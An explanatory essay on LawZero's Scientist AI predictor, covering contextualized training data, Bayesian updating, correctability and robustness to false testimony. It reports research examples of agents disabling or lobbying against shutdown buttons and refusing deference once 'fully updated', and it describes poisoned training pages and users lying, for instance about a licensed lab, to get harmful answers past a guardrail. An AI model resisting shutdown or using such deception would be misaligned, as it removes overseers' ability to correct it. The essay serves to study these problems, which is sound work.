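# Can an AI predictor be easy to correct and hard to deceive?

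## How a predictor can learn from what people say without taking it as true

A predictor is an AI system that takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its developers do not train it to bring about any outcome, so they do not reward it for what happens after it answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

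Interest in such systems comes from a worry that ordinary language models may acquire goals nobody chose. Developers first train a model to imitate human text, then reward it for answers that people approve of. Either step may instill such goals, since human text is full of people pursuing their own aims and rewarding approval favors flattery. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "implicit agency" for the resulting goal-directed behavior, which the designers never specified and may not be able to detect. A system that only estimates probabilities might avoid this and still be useful for forecasting, weighing scientific hypotheses, or judging whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

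The predictor still has to learn about the world from somewhere, and most of what people have written is testimony, meaning assertions that may be true or false. Testimony is also the obvious way to correct a predictor, since someone who knows better can tell it that it is wrong. How the predictor treats testimony therefore affects both what it learns and how easily people can correct it.

### The Scientist AI

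The most developed design for a goal-free predictor is the Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues first proposed in February 2025. That June, Bengio founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) gives a non-technical overview. Bengio and colleagues published the formal safety argument that July.

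If the argument holds, a restriction on training called consequence invariance makes the predictor goal-free. LawZero illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to forecast Brazil's result. The player could make an accurate forecast by predicting a loss and then throwing the game. Rewarding accuracy can therefore also reward steering events. The restriction removes that incentive by scoring the predictor only on how well it accounts for a fixed dataset. The effects of its answers on the world never feed back into the same training run.

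The system has three stages, which Bengio and colleagues call ingest, predict and deploy. The ingest stage turns raw text into records. The predict stage trains the predictor on those records and queries it. The deploy stage controls which answers leave the system.

### Ingest: separating facts from assertions

Fornasiere and colleagues start from two problems with training on human text. People write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a system trained directly on their words learns patterns of goal-seeking along with the facts. Many of their statements are also false. But even when a statement is false, it is true that a particular source made it at a particular time. For example, Ptolemy did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though it doesn't.

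Contextualization rewrites the training data to make use of this. Every record must be exactly one of two kinds. A *factual record* is a direct measurement, the output of an executed program, or a proven statement, and it enters the dataset as true. A *communication act* records that a named source said something, along with the venue and date, without implying that the statement is true.

Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a factual record. Their example of a communication act is that the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². This record is accurate because the list contains that statement, whether or not the statement is true. The table gives more examples from the same paper and from LawZero.

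| Raw text | What enters the dataset | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "The average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F" | The same sentence, as a verified measurement | Factual record |
| "Global average temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035" | A named source claimed this, in a stated context | Communication act |
| "Red is the best color" | Yoshua Bengio said this | Communication act, expressing a preference |
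| "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said this | Communication act, making no claim at all |

One advantage of the scheme is that its designers don't have to settle whether a moral claim like "torture is wrong" can be true or false in the way a temperature reading can. People disagree about that, but the designers can put "A said that torture is wrong" into the data, because everyone agrees that this sentence is either true or false.

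The sorting rule classes every record as a communication act, meaning something somebody said, unless it is a measurement, a computation or a proof. Even scientific theories in published papers count as communication acts. The boundary is less clear in practice. "The Earth orbits the Sun" is neither an instrument reading nor a theorem, and LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements. Bengio and colleagues allow the designers of the process to give some scientific statements factual status, so a person, or a program that a person wrote, must decide whether the evidence is good enough. This decision matters a lot because the mathematics treats every factual record as certain, even if it is false.

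### Predict: the truth of a claim as something to infer

The data now contain the fact that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth accelerates upward. A user will usually want to know whether it does, so the design needs a latent variable, which is a quantity that is inferred from observations rather than observed directly. Whenever a communication act asserts a claim, the truth of that claim becomes a latent variable, and the predictor assigns it a probability. The probability should be negligible for the Flat Earth claim because it fits so badly with everything else in the data.

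The wording that marks factual records is also used for these unobserved hypotheses, so a sentence in factual form is not necessarily an established fact. It may be a hypothesis whose probability the predictor has to estimate. This lets a user ask either whether a claim is true or whether someone made it. The predictor should give "The Sun revolves around the Earth" a probability near 0 and "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" a probability near 1.

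The talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* explains why natural language matters here. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned about things that never appear as labeled examples in its training data. A model may represent the hidden cause of what it observes without giving users a way to ask about that cause. If the hidden variables have names in ordinary English, a user can at least ask about them.

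The predictor's answer may not mean what the user thinks it means. Outside mathematics and the formal sciences, nearly all the training data will be communication acts. A predictor could become very good at modeling what people say about diplomacy, for example, and then answer a factual question about it by reporting what people would say. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies. The first is a training rule for the Explainer, a component that proposes unobserved statements that might explain a given record. When the record is a communication act, one of those statements must be that the claim it makes is true. Training then adjusts the predictor's probability for the claim itself, even in fields with no factual records.

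Their second reply is that facts explain more than habits of speech do. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that fact accounts for what chemists in many laboratories and languages write about it. A model without the fact has to explain each remark separately, which makes it a longer and worse explanation of the data. This argument is plausible for chemistry but weaker wherever many people share a mistake for a common reason, because that reason explains their remarks just as compactly. Bengio and colleagues treat the point as an assumption and propose ways to test it, such as giving the predictor the same claim both as a fact and as something someone said, or checking that its answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation.

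### Bayes's rule in odds form

The arithmetic that takes a predictor from "someone said it" to "it is probably true" is Bayes's rule. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write $H$ for the claim and $E$ for a piece of evidence:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

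The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds that the claim is true before considering the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Their product is the posterior odds, the odds after considering the evidence.

Suppose that one village well in five is contaminated, so the prior odds that a given well is contaminated are 1 to 4. A resident reports that it is. Residents report about 90% of contaminated wells and mistakenly report about 10% of clean ones, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 9 to 4, a probability of 9/13, or about 69%. Counting wells gives the same answer. Among 100 wells, residents report 18 of the 20 contaminated ones and 8 of the 80 clean ones, so 18 of the 26 reports are true.

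The report moved the estimate a long way without anyone treating it as true. How far it moved depended on the likelihood ratio, which measures how closely this kind of assertion tracks the facts. If the residents complained about every well, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 20%. A second resident who only repeated the first one's words would not change the estimate further, but one who tested the water independently, with the same error rates, would multiply the odds by 9 again, to 81 to 4, or about 95%.

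Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point with the example of an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A language model trained on that text in the ordinary way learns to produce the claim, and every further copy makes the fault worse. In contextualized data, each copy is recorded as someone saying the Earth is flat, so it mostly carries information about that person. This protection depends on the predictor learning from the data which sources are reliable and which copy one another, since it isn't given a likelihood ratio for each source. To learn this, it can use the names and dates attached to each communication act.

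The Scientist AI applies the rule with its entire dataset as the evidence. Its prior spreads probability broadly over possible causal models of the world, and might, for instance, favor those with shorter descriptions. Nobody can compute the resulting posterior exactly, so a neural network is trained to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when all of the predictor's answers match the posterior. They call a predictor honest when it aims to match this posterior and ignores the effects its answers might have. Such a predictor can still be wrong because of a bad prior, too little data or too little computing power.

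The network may either give a probability directly, or the Explainer may propose unobserved statements and the system then averages over them. Suppose the chance that someone in the village will fall ill this month is 50% if the well is contaminated and 10% if it is clean. If the chance of contamination is 69%, the average is 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 38%. By the law of total probability, the direct answer should be the same. As *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out, a predictor that violates this law gives answers that depend on how someone breaks up the question.

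### Deploy: what leaves the system

The Scaffold, a separate layer of ordinary, inspectable code, receives the predictor's number. A guardrail estimates the harm that releasing the number might do, and the Scaffold then releases or withholds it. The whole system's output can therefore differ from the predictor's estimate.

The predictor keeps no memory between queries, and its training data stay fixed during a training run. New information can reach it either in the context of a query, where it affects only that answer, or as a record that developers add to the dataset for a later training run.

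### What does not exist yet

Bengio and colleagues specify the requirements contextualization must meet, but they say they provide no completed algorithm for it. This is a large gap, because the missing algorithm would have to handle all the hard cases: which scientific statements count as verified, who the real source of an anonymous page is, and whether a sentence makes a claim or a joke. LawZero also cannot simply use an existing language model as the predictor, since the design calls for training on contextualized data from the start, though Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing model as an experiment.

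In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. In September, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. No LawZero paper up to early December 2026 appears to provide the contextualization algorithm. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

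### Two demands on a predictor

The safety argument addresses only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes among the problems it leaves out. Anyone relying on such a system would still need to deal with both.

A predictor should be correctable, meaning that an operator who tells it the truth can change its output when it is wrong, especially when it is confidently wrong. An operator is a person or body with legitimate authority to correct the predictor. The predictor should also be robust to false testimony, meaning that its output stays accurate when somebody tells it something false.

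False testimony can come from poisoned inputs, such as web pages that an attacker plants where they will end up in the training data or in a document attached to a query. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to make these attacks less effective but not to rule them out. Malicious users can also assert falsehoods in their queries to get the answer they want. Sincere operators can be mistaken too, and because they are entitled to issue corrections, their false corrections arrive with the same authority and by the same route as their true ones.

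## What it means for a predictor to be correctable

Measuring how correctable a predictor is takes two numbers, one for how wrong it is at the start and one for how far a true correction has to move it. Let $q_0$ be the probability that the predictor gives to the true answer before the correction, and $q_1$ the probability it gives afterwards. Then correctability is

$$C(\varepsilon,\tau) = P\big(q_1 \ge \tau \;\big|\; q_0 \le \varepsilon \text{ and an operator asserts the true answer}\big)$$

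With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\tau = 0.5$, this is the share of the predictor's thousand-to-one errors in which a single true correction raises the probability of the truth to at least 50%. The threshold $\varepsilon$ should be small because a predictor that already gives the truth a 40% chance will cross 50% after almost any informed comment, and operators most need corrections to work where the predictor gives the truth almost no chance.

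### Corrigibility, obedience and learning

AI safety researchers call accepting correction "corrigibility", but the term describes agents, meaning systems that choose actions to bring about outcomes. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction in at least four ways. It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the problem. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

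These conditions are hard to meet because an agent usually achieves more of its goal by staying on. Suppose an agent values its normal work at 10 and a shutdown at 4, and its programmers will press the button with probability one half. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average. If disabling the button takes 1 away from the value of its work, disabling it is worth 9, so the agent disables it. If the designers raise the value of a shutdown to 20, the agent does better by provoking its programmers into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues proved that the first failure occurs whenever the value of a shutdown is far enough below that of normal work, and the second whenever it is far enough above. In their simplest model, both incentives disappear if the two outcomes are worth the same to the agent, but they found no design that met all their conditions.

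Researchers disagree about how much progress anyone has made since. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still reports little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* presents what its abstract calls the first complete formal solution for one standard model, the off-switch game. The solution splits the agent's goal into five parts, including deference and task reward, and ranks them so that a lower part can never outweigh a higher one.

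A goal-free predictor mostly avoids this problem, because it has no reason to disable a button or mislead the person about to press it. It also won't repair a broken button, since it doesn't act.

Obedience is a narrower property than corrigibility. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define obedience to a shutdown request as $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$, where $H=0$ means a human requests shutdown and $S=0$ means the system has shut down. The "do" means the request is imposed from outside, so the condition covers requests the agent would otherwise have prevented.

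An agent can follow every instruction it receives and still fail to be corrigible. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. Electric cars always earn 1. The agent switches to electric cars as soon as the button is pressed, but before then it diverts production into lobbying to delay the press. With enough lobbying power, it pushes the press past the end of the run.

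For a predictor, obedience would mean outputting whatever an operator asserts. Correctability is a weaker requirement because it covers only true assertions.

Correctability also differs from ordinary learning, which is improvement with data in general. A predictor may become more accurate every month and still make the same few confident errors. Those errors would hardly affect its average score, and an operator who found one couldn't fix it by pointing it out. Learning from feedback isn't the same as corrigibility in agents either. Holtman warns that an agent that accepts amendments to its instructions has an incentive to manipulate people into giving it amendments that suit its goal.

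### Why a predictor without motives may still not move

Suppose a predictor gives odds of a million to one against a claim that happens to be true. An operator who knows better asserts it. This operator asserts 99% of true claims of this kind and 1% of false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 99. Bayes's rule gives

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 99 = \frac{99}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

which is a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The correction has made the truth 99 times more probable, and the output still rounds to zero. The calculation is also generous to the operator, because it holds the operator's reliability fixed, and so stark a contradiction would normally lower the predictor's estimate of that too.

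A single correction would need a likelihood ratio of a million to reach even odds, which would require an operator who almost never asserts a false claim of this kind. Corrections from three independent operators, each with a likelihood ratio of 99, would raise the probability of the truth to 49%, and a fourth would raise it to 99%. Operators who all read the same memo are not independent, so these figures would not apply to them.

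Resisting correction is not a fault if the predictor's million-to-one odds are right. Suppose a well-calibrated predictor gives those odds against each of a million and one claims, and only one is true. The operator will very probably assert the true claim, but will also assert about 10,000 of the false ones. Only about one in 10,000 of these corrections is right, so the predictor should give them little weight. Resisting correction is a fault when the predictor's confidence is unjustified, so it matters how a predictor comes to give million-to-one odds against a true claim.

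### How the confidence builds up

For example, a village might test its well with a kit that can't detect the chemical contaminating it. The predictor starts with even odds that the well is clean. It assumes that a clean well always gives a clean reading and that a contaminated one does so by chance one time in ten, so each clean reading multiplies the odds that the well is clean by 10. After six clean readings the odds are a million to one, and the operator's correction raises the probability of contamination to only 1 in 10,000. After twelve the odds are a trillion to one, and the same correction raises it to only about 1 in 10 billion.

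Every reading in this example is a true record of what the kit displayed. The error is in the class of models, which includes no model of a kit that fails the same way every time, so the predictor counts each repeat of the failure as new evidence. It also can't discover the problem by checking its forecasts of the next reading, because it will forecast clean readings and the kit will keep producing them.

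A bad prior can have the same effect. Suppose the class does include a kit that cannot detect the contaminant, but the prior gives it a probability of one in a trillion. Confidence then climbs almost as before and levels off only near a trillion to one.

More data of a different kind, such as a laboratory test or a run of illness in the village, would help here. Bengio and colleagues rely on such data when they argue that their predictor becomes accurate with enough data and computation. They assume that at least one model in the class is correct and that the data become informative enough to identify it. If both assumptions hold, evidence eventually overcomes a bad prior. They support the first by letting models be computer programs of any length, which should cover every known scientific theory. The class is therefore unlikely to leave out the blind kit, but the blind kit may still get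 little weight, and the data may not include the laboratory test.

A false factual record is worse still. If the dataset contains "the kit read clean", the predictor can in principle learn that the kit is faulty. But if it contains "the well is clean", the predictor assigns that claim infinite odds, which no correction can change. It then has to fit later evidence around the mistake, taking illness in the village as evidence of some other cause and a resident's report of contamination as evidence that the resident is unreliable, so more data produce more false conclusions. Bengio and colleagues expect such records to be rare and recommend checking data quality and abstaining more often where the stakes are high.

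The neural network can also get the calculation wrong. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training there may be queries on which it is overconfident. They argue that more training makes these queries rarer, but that does little to help an operator who has already found one. Unlike the other errors, though, this kind might be fixable without new information. If the exact posterior is 50%, for example, the evidence already supports the operator, and more computation could correct the answer.

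### The same problem in agents

Researchers first debated a version of this problem for AI agents. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposed assistance games, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences but doesn't know what they are. It has to learn them from what the person says and does.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* works through a simple case, the off-switch game. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games.) The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let the person decide. Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, with equal probability, and the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. Proposing is worth 5 on average, because the person will stop the bad action. So the machine defers to the person even though no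 one programmed it to obey.

The machine gains from proposing the action to the person, instead of simply acting, only because it is uncertain what the action is worth. Once it is certain that the action is worth +10, proposing and acting are both worth 10. If it also expects the person to make mistakes, proposing is worth less than acting.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) built an objection on this called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a machine that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which rules out blue. Guessing between the other two gives the machine a 50% chance of being right, so letting people take over may look better. But the machine expects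 to do better still by refusing the shutdown, finding out what people want, and then producing that. If its way of learning preferences is wrong, it may end up producing something nobody wants, and by then it has no uncertainty left to make it defer.

Russell replied that having a machine search for human values is real progress over having programmers write them down, just as an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Russell also said the machine would still let people switch it off, because it starts from a weak prior and converges gradually. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning values would be simpler than a full list of them, but said that if the rule is wrong, the machine will do the wrong thing it has learned, and having learned it from people won't make the machine any easier to shut down.

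The disagreement is about what happens when the learning rule contains a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one run out of ten, a programming error has flipped a sign, and the machine calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The risky action then looks better than the safe one whatever $\theta$ is, so nothing the human says about $\theta$ changes the machine's choice. In 5% of runs the human loses 50 as a result, an average loss of 2.5 across all runs, which is more than the human could ever gain from the game.

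Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine treats a shutdown order as more information about $\theta$, and no value of $\theta$ makes shutting down look best. Carey notes that a trivial change to the example would make a wrong prior produce the same failure. The theorem that such machines defer assumes that their posterior is correct, and it won't be if the prior or the reward function is bad.

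This closely matches the case of the village well. The predictor treats the operator's words as evidence about the well, but its mistake is in its model of the kit. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* makes the general point that an assistance game lets people correct a machine's beliefs about its objective, but ideally they would also be able to correct it at every level above that.

Unlike a fully updated agent, which may fight its operators, a fully updated predictor only keeps giving the same wrong answer, and its operators remain free to switch it off, ignore it or rebuild it. Carey's remedy was a small, verified module that carries out shutdown commands even if the rest of the system is faulty, but Carey then had to worry about agents finding a way around it. A predictor has no incentive to look for one. However, such a module would only override the predictor's output and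 leave the underlying estimate as wrong as before.

### Keeping a predictor movable

One reply is to always assign some probability to the model being wrong. In the well example, suppose the predictor allows a 1% chance that the kit cannot detect whatever might be contaminating the water. Clean readings can then never push the odds against contamination past about 100 to 1, because a kit with that flaw would give clean readings even if the water were contaminated. The table shows the probability of contamination after one correction with a likelihood ratio of 99.

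| Clean readings | No allowance for a blind kit | 1% allowance for a blind kit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 66% |
| 4 | 1% | 50% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 12 | 0.00000001% | 50% |

With the allowance, evidence from the kit stops diluting the correction, but somebody has to think of the blind kit first. A general hypothesis that "something is wrong with my model" doesn't specify which readings to expect, so Bayes's rule can't be applied until someone supplies a likelihood. Carey raises much the same difficulty, arguing that a system would need to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, which is far too much to compute. Another drawback is that the ceiling also applies to wells that really are clean, so a mistaken operator can move the predictor just as far as a correct one.

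Another reply is to discount old evidence. If each reading counts half as much as the one after it, the total never exceeds the weight of two fresh readings, and the odds again stay below 100 to 1. An advantage is that nobody needs to guess what is wrong. But evidence doesn't become less true with age, and a predictor built this way would lose justified confidence as fast as unjustified confidence. It would also estimate something other than the posterior. Neither discounting nor an allowance for model error helps with a false factual record, because the predictor treats the record as certain however much it discounts the other evidence.

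That leaves retraining, which can in principle fix every kind of error, but only if the developers change the right thing. If the Scientist AI's developers add the operator's statement to the dataset as one more communication act, it still has a likelihood ratio of 99 against million-to-one odds. To fix the error, they must delete or relabel the bad record, widen the class of models, change the prior, or add evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses. So they need to know what caused the error as well as the right answer, and the operator may know only the right answer.

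### Two hard cases

Suppose an operator tells the predictor that the well is contaminated, and its answer rises from almost 0 to 95%. In the same context, someone then asks how likely a villager is to fall ill this month. The risk is still 50% if the well is contaminated and 10% if it is clean, so the forecast should now be 48%. A predictor that still answers 10% has changed its answer about the well without changing the forecasts that depend on it. It would pass the test $C(\varepsilon,\tau)$ on the question the operator raised, but it would mislead anyone deciding whether to drink the water.

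An exact posterior can't give inconsistent answers like this, since they all follow from one probability distribution, but a neural network can. Bengio and colleagues intend their training objective to penalize such inconsistencies, which should make them less common without ruling them out. A sound test of correctability therefore has to include questions whose answers depend on the correction, as well as the corrected claim. It also needs a standard for how long the change must last. The Scientist AI doesn't carry a correction from one query to the next, so a second user who asks about the illness will get 10% again.

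The other hard case is a predictor that starts out right. It gives a true claim a probability of 99.9%, an operator mistakenly denies the claim, and the output drops to 5%. The drop isn't evidence of correctability, which concerns only true corrections. But $C(\varepsilon,\tau)$ wouldn't count it as a failure, because it covers only cases where the predictor starts out wrong. A predictor that repeated whatever its operators said would get a perfect score. Carey and Everitt face the same gap with shutdown. Their proof that an obedient agent benefits the human also requires the human to ask for a shutdown whenever one is needed. The matching requirement for a predictor would be that its operator is never wrong.

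## What it means to resist false testimony

Operators are sometimes wrong and other people lie, so a predictor also needs a measure of how well it withstands false assertions. Let $q_0$ be the probability that it gives to the true answer when no false testimony reaches it, and $q_1(T)$ the probability that it gives once false testimony $T$ does. Robustness to false testimony is then

$$R(\eta,\tau) = P\Big(\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}} q_1(T) \ge \tau \;\Big|\; q_0 \ge \eta\Big)$$

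Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of false statements that a particular person could make to the predictor. With $\eta = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.8$, $R$ is the share of well-answered questions on which no statement in $\mathcal{T}$ would lower the probability of the truth below 80%.

The formula takes the minimum because an attacker will look for the most damaging message. Sincere operators don't choose their mistakes for their effect, so an average over the mistakes they actually make is a fairer test for them. If the false testimony enters through the training data, measuring $q_0$ requires training a second predictor on the same data without that testimony.

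A predictor that ignored all testimony would get a perfect score for resisting false testimony, but it would learn almost nothing. One that learns from testimony will sometimes fail even if it reasons flawlessly. Suppose a resident of the village where one well in five is contaminated mistakenly reports that a clean well is contaminated. The predictor's probability that the well is clean falls from 80% to 31%. It has applied Bayes's rule correctly but ended up further from the truth, because it can't tell which reports are mistaken.

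### Who supplies the false testimony

Poisoned inputs, malicious users and mistaken operators differ in what they control.

| | Poisoned inputs | Malicious users | Mistaken operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of records | Possibly thousands, though filters may remove many | As many as fit in a query, often with repeated tries | Usually one or a few |
| Content | Anything that survives filtering | Anything, revised after each answer | Whatever the operator sincerely believes |
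| Claimed identity | Any name the attacker can put on a page | Any name, unless the system checks | The operator's own |
| Timing | Before training, or before someone attaches the document to a query | During the user's own query | When the operator thinks the predictor is wrong |

Poisoned training data can affect every later user, whereas a lie in a query to the Scientist AI affects only that answer. The lie can still mislead the guardrail, which uses the same predictor to estimate harm. A user might falsely claim to work in a licensed laboratory to get a dangerous answer released.

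Mistaken operators have the least control, and they aren't trying to deceive anyone. But they speak up when the predictor disagrees with them, so their false corrections apply mostly to claims it had right.

### A source of unknown reliability

The predictor usually has to judge a claim and the person making it at the same time. Philosophers have a standard model for this. Bovens and Hartmann applied it to laboratory instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) and extended it to witnesses in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003).

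In the model, a claim $X$ has prior probability $h$. The source is reliable with probability $r$, and otherwise it is a randomizer. A reliable source asserts $X$ if $X$ is true and denies it if $X$ is false. A randomizer asserts $X$ with probability $a$ whether or not $X$ is true. The source's reliability doesn't depend on whether $X$ is true.

An assertion of $X$ can come about in three ways. The claim may be true and the source reliable, which has probability $hr$. The claim may be true and the source a randomizer that happened to assert it, which has probability $h(1-r)a$. Or the claim may be false and the source a randomizer, which has probability $(1-h)(1-r)a$. These add up to $hr + (1-r)a$, so Bayes's rule gives

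$$P(X \mid \text{source says } X) = \frac{h\,[\,r + (1-r)a\,]}{hr + (1-r)a}$$

$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{source says } X) = \frac{hr}{hr + (1-r)a}$$

The likelihood ratio of the assertion is $1 + \frac{r}{(1-r)a}$.

Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of one in a million to the claim and 0.9 to the source being reliable, with $a = 0.5$. The likelihood ratio is 19, so the assertion raises the probability of the claim to about 0.00002. The probability that the source is reliable falls from 0.9 to about 0.00002.

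In 10 million such cases, the claim is true in 10. Reliable sources assert it in 9 of those. Randomizers assert it in about 500,000 of the cases where it is false, so nearly everyone who asserts it is a randomizer.

If the predictor's one-in-a-million estimate is sound, trusting people less when they contradict it protects the predictor from liars and cranks. But if the estimate is a confident error, the predictor loses trust in the operator who noticed the mistake. Before the correction, that operator's word could have moved an unrelated claim from 50% to 95%, but afterwards it moves the claim only to 50.001%.

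The operator loses nearly all influence only because the model assumes that reliable sources never err. If they instead err 1% of the time, trust in the operator (the estimated probability that the operator is reliable) falls to 15%, and the operator can still raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 57%. Trust can also recover if a laboratory test later proves the claim true, rising in the original model to about 95%, higher than where it began. A Scientist AI would carry the loss of trust over to other queries only if developers added the exchange to a later dataset.

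Another limitation is that the model treats an unreliable source as guessing at random, never as lying systematically. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) discusses this in detail and compares the model with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which spreads probability over every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong. Trust can fall more gently in Olsson's model. For example, if the probability density for a source being right a fraction $x$ of the time is proportional to $x^8$, its average reliability starts at 0.9, and one assertion of a million-to-one claim lowers that average to 0.82.

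After nine such assertions, each about a different claim, the average is 0.47. The source now looks wrong more often than right, so a tenth assertion makes its claim slightly less probable. An operator who had corrected nine confident errors would therefore push the predictor the wrong way with a tenth correction. Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that the listener's prior beliefs can decide whether a report counts for or against a claim. They conclude from their simulations that neither model solves the basic problem that the listener has to judge a claim by its source while also judging the source by that claim.

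### What agreement is worth

An operator whose first correction fails might repeat it. Bovens and Hartmann prove that, in their model, a second positive report from the same instrument always adds support, because an unreliable instrument answers at random each time and so would probably not keep giving the same answer. With the numbers above, seventeen identical reports would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million claim to 54%. The model fits people poorly, because a person who is lying or mistaken will usually repeat the same statement whenever asked. If an unreliable source guesses once and then repeats that guess, the repeated reports add no support.

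Independent sources add much more, especially when they agree on something unlikely. Suppose two witnesses each have a 50% chance of being reliable and otherwise pick a suspect at random. If they name the same person out of two suspects, that person is guilty with probability 90%. With a hundred suspects, the probability is 99%, even though the person named was less likely to be guilty to begin with, because two guessers would rarely pick the same name. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book, calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

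It fails if the witnesses have talked to each other. Let $c$ be the probability that all the sources share an origin that would make them say $X$ whether or not it is true, such as a press release, an old textbook or one person with many accounts. If $X$ is false, the chance that they all say it is at least $c$. If $X$ is true, the chance is at most 1. Therefore

$$\frac{P(\text{all say } X \mid X)}{P(\text{all say } X \mid \text{not } X)} \le \frac{1}{c}$$

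However many sources agree, their joint likelihood ratio cannot exceed $1/c$. In the table, each source would have a likelihood ratio of 19 on its own, and there is a 1% chance that the sources share an origin.

| Sources that all say $X$ | Joint ratio if certainly independent | Joint ratio with a 1% chance of a shared origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 16 |
| 2 | 361 | 72 |
| 3 | 6,859 | 85 |
| 5 | about 2.5 million | 78 |
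| 10 | about 6 trillion | 60 |

The last column never reaches 100, and it falls after the third source. When a claim is true, each of these sources asserts it 95% of the time, so ten independent ones would all assert it only 60% of the time. Sources with a shared origin always agree, so perfect agreement among many imperfect sources starts to suggest copying.

The ceiling limits attackers and operators equally. Four independent operators, each with a likelihood ratio of 99, could overturn mistaken odds of a million to one against a true claim, but only if the predictor treated their independence as certain. With a 1% chance of a shared origin, even a thousand operators couldn't raise the claim's probability above about 1 in 10,000. To reach even odds, that chance, $c$, would have to be no more than one in a million.

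More witnesses of the same kind won't lower $c$, but a different kind of witness might. Claveau, a philosopher of science, describes evidence as more varied when its sources share fewer possible reasons for being unreliable. Sources are often only partly independent. Claveau's example is the ICARUS experiment, which could check the OPERA group's evidence for faster-than-light neutrinos but was not fully independent of it.

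### Earning trust to spend on one lie

A liar can also tell the truth for a long time before lying. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person with unknown motives. In these models, that person benefits from building a reputation by being consistently accurate and useful, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting that reputation to deceive.

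In the randomizer model, a source can very easily earn enough trust to deceive the predictor. Suppose a new source starts with a 50% chance of being reliable and makes twenty statements, each as likely to be true as false beforehand. Each statement that checks out doubles the odds that the source is reliable, so if all twenty do, the odds reach about a million to one. The source's next assertion then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 million, so one lie can raise the probability of a falsehood from one in a million to 68%.

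The mistake is to treat reliability as a fixed trait. A predictor should also consider that the source may be a strategist, who tells the truth until a particular lie becomes worthwhile. A good record rules out the randomizer but doesn't distinguish an honest source from a strategist, since both would have produced it. If one source in a hundred with a spotless record is a strategist on this question, the likelihood ratio of the crucial assertion is at most 100. This is the same ceiling as for a shared origin, and it again applies to honest sources too.

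The probability a predictor assigns to a source being a strategist should depend on the stakes. Hardly anyone would spend years building a reputation to lie about the boiling point of a solvent, but someone might do so to get a harmful request past a guardrail. A source's average accuracy is therefore not enough to judge a particular statement, because an attacker chooses which statement to lie about.

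### Flooding the internet with the flat Earth

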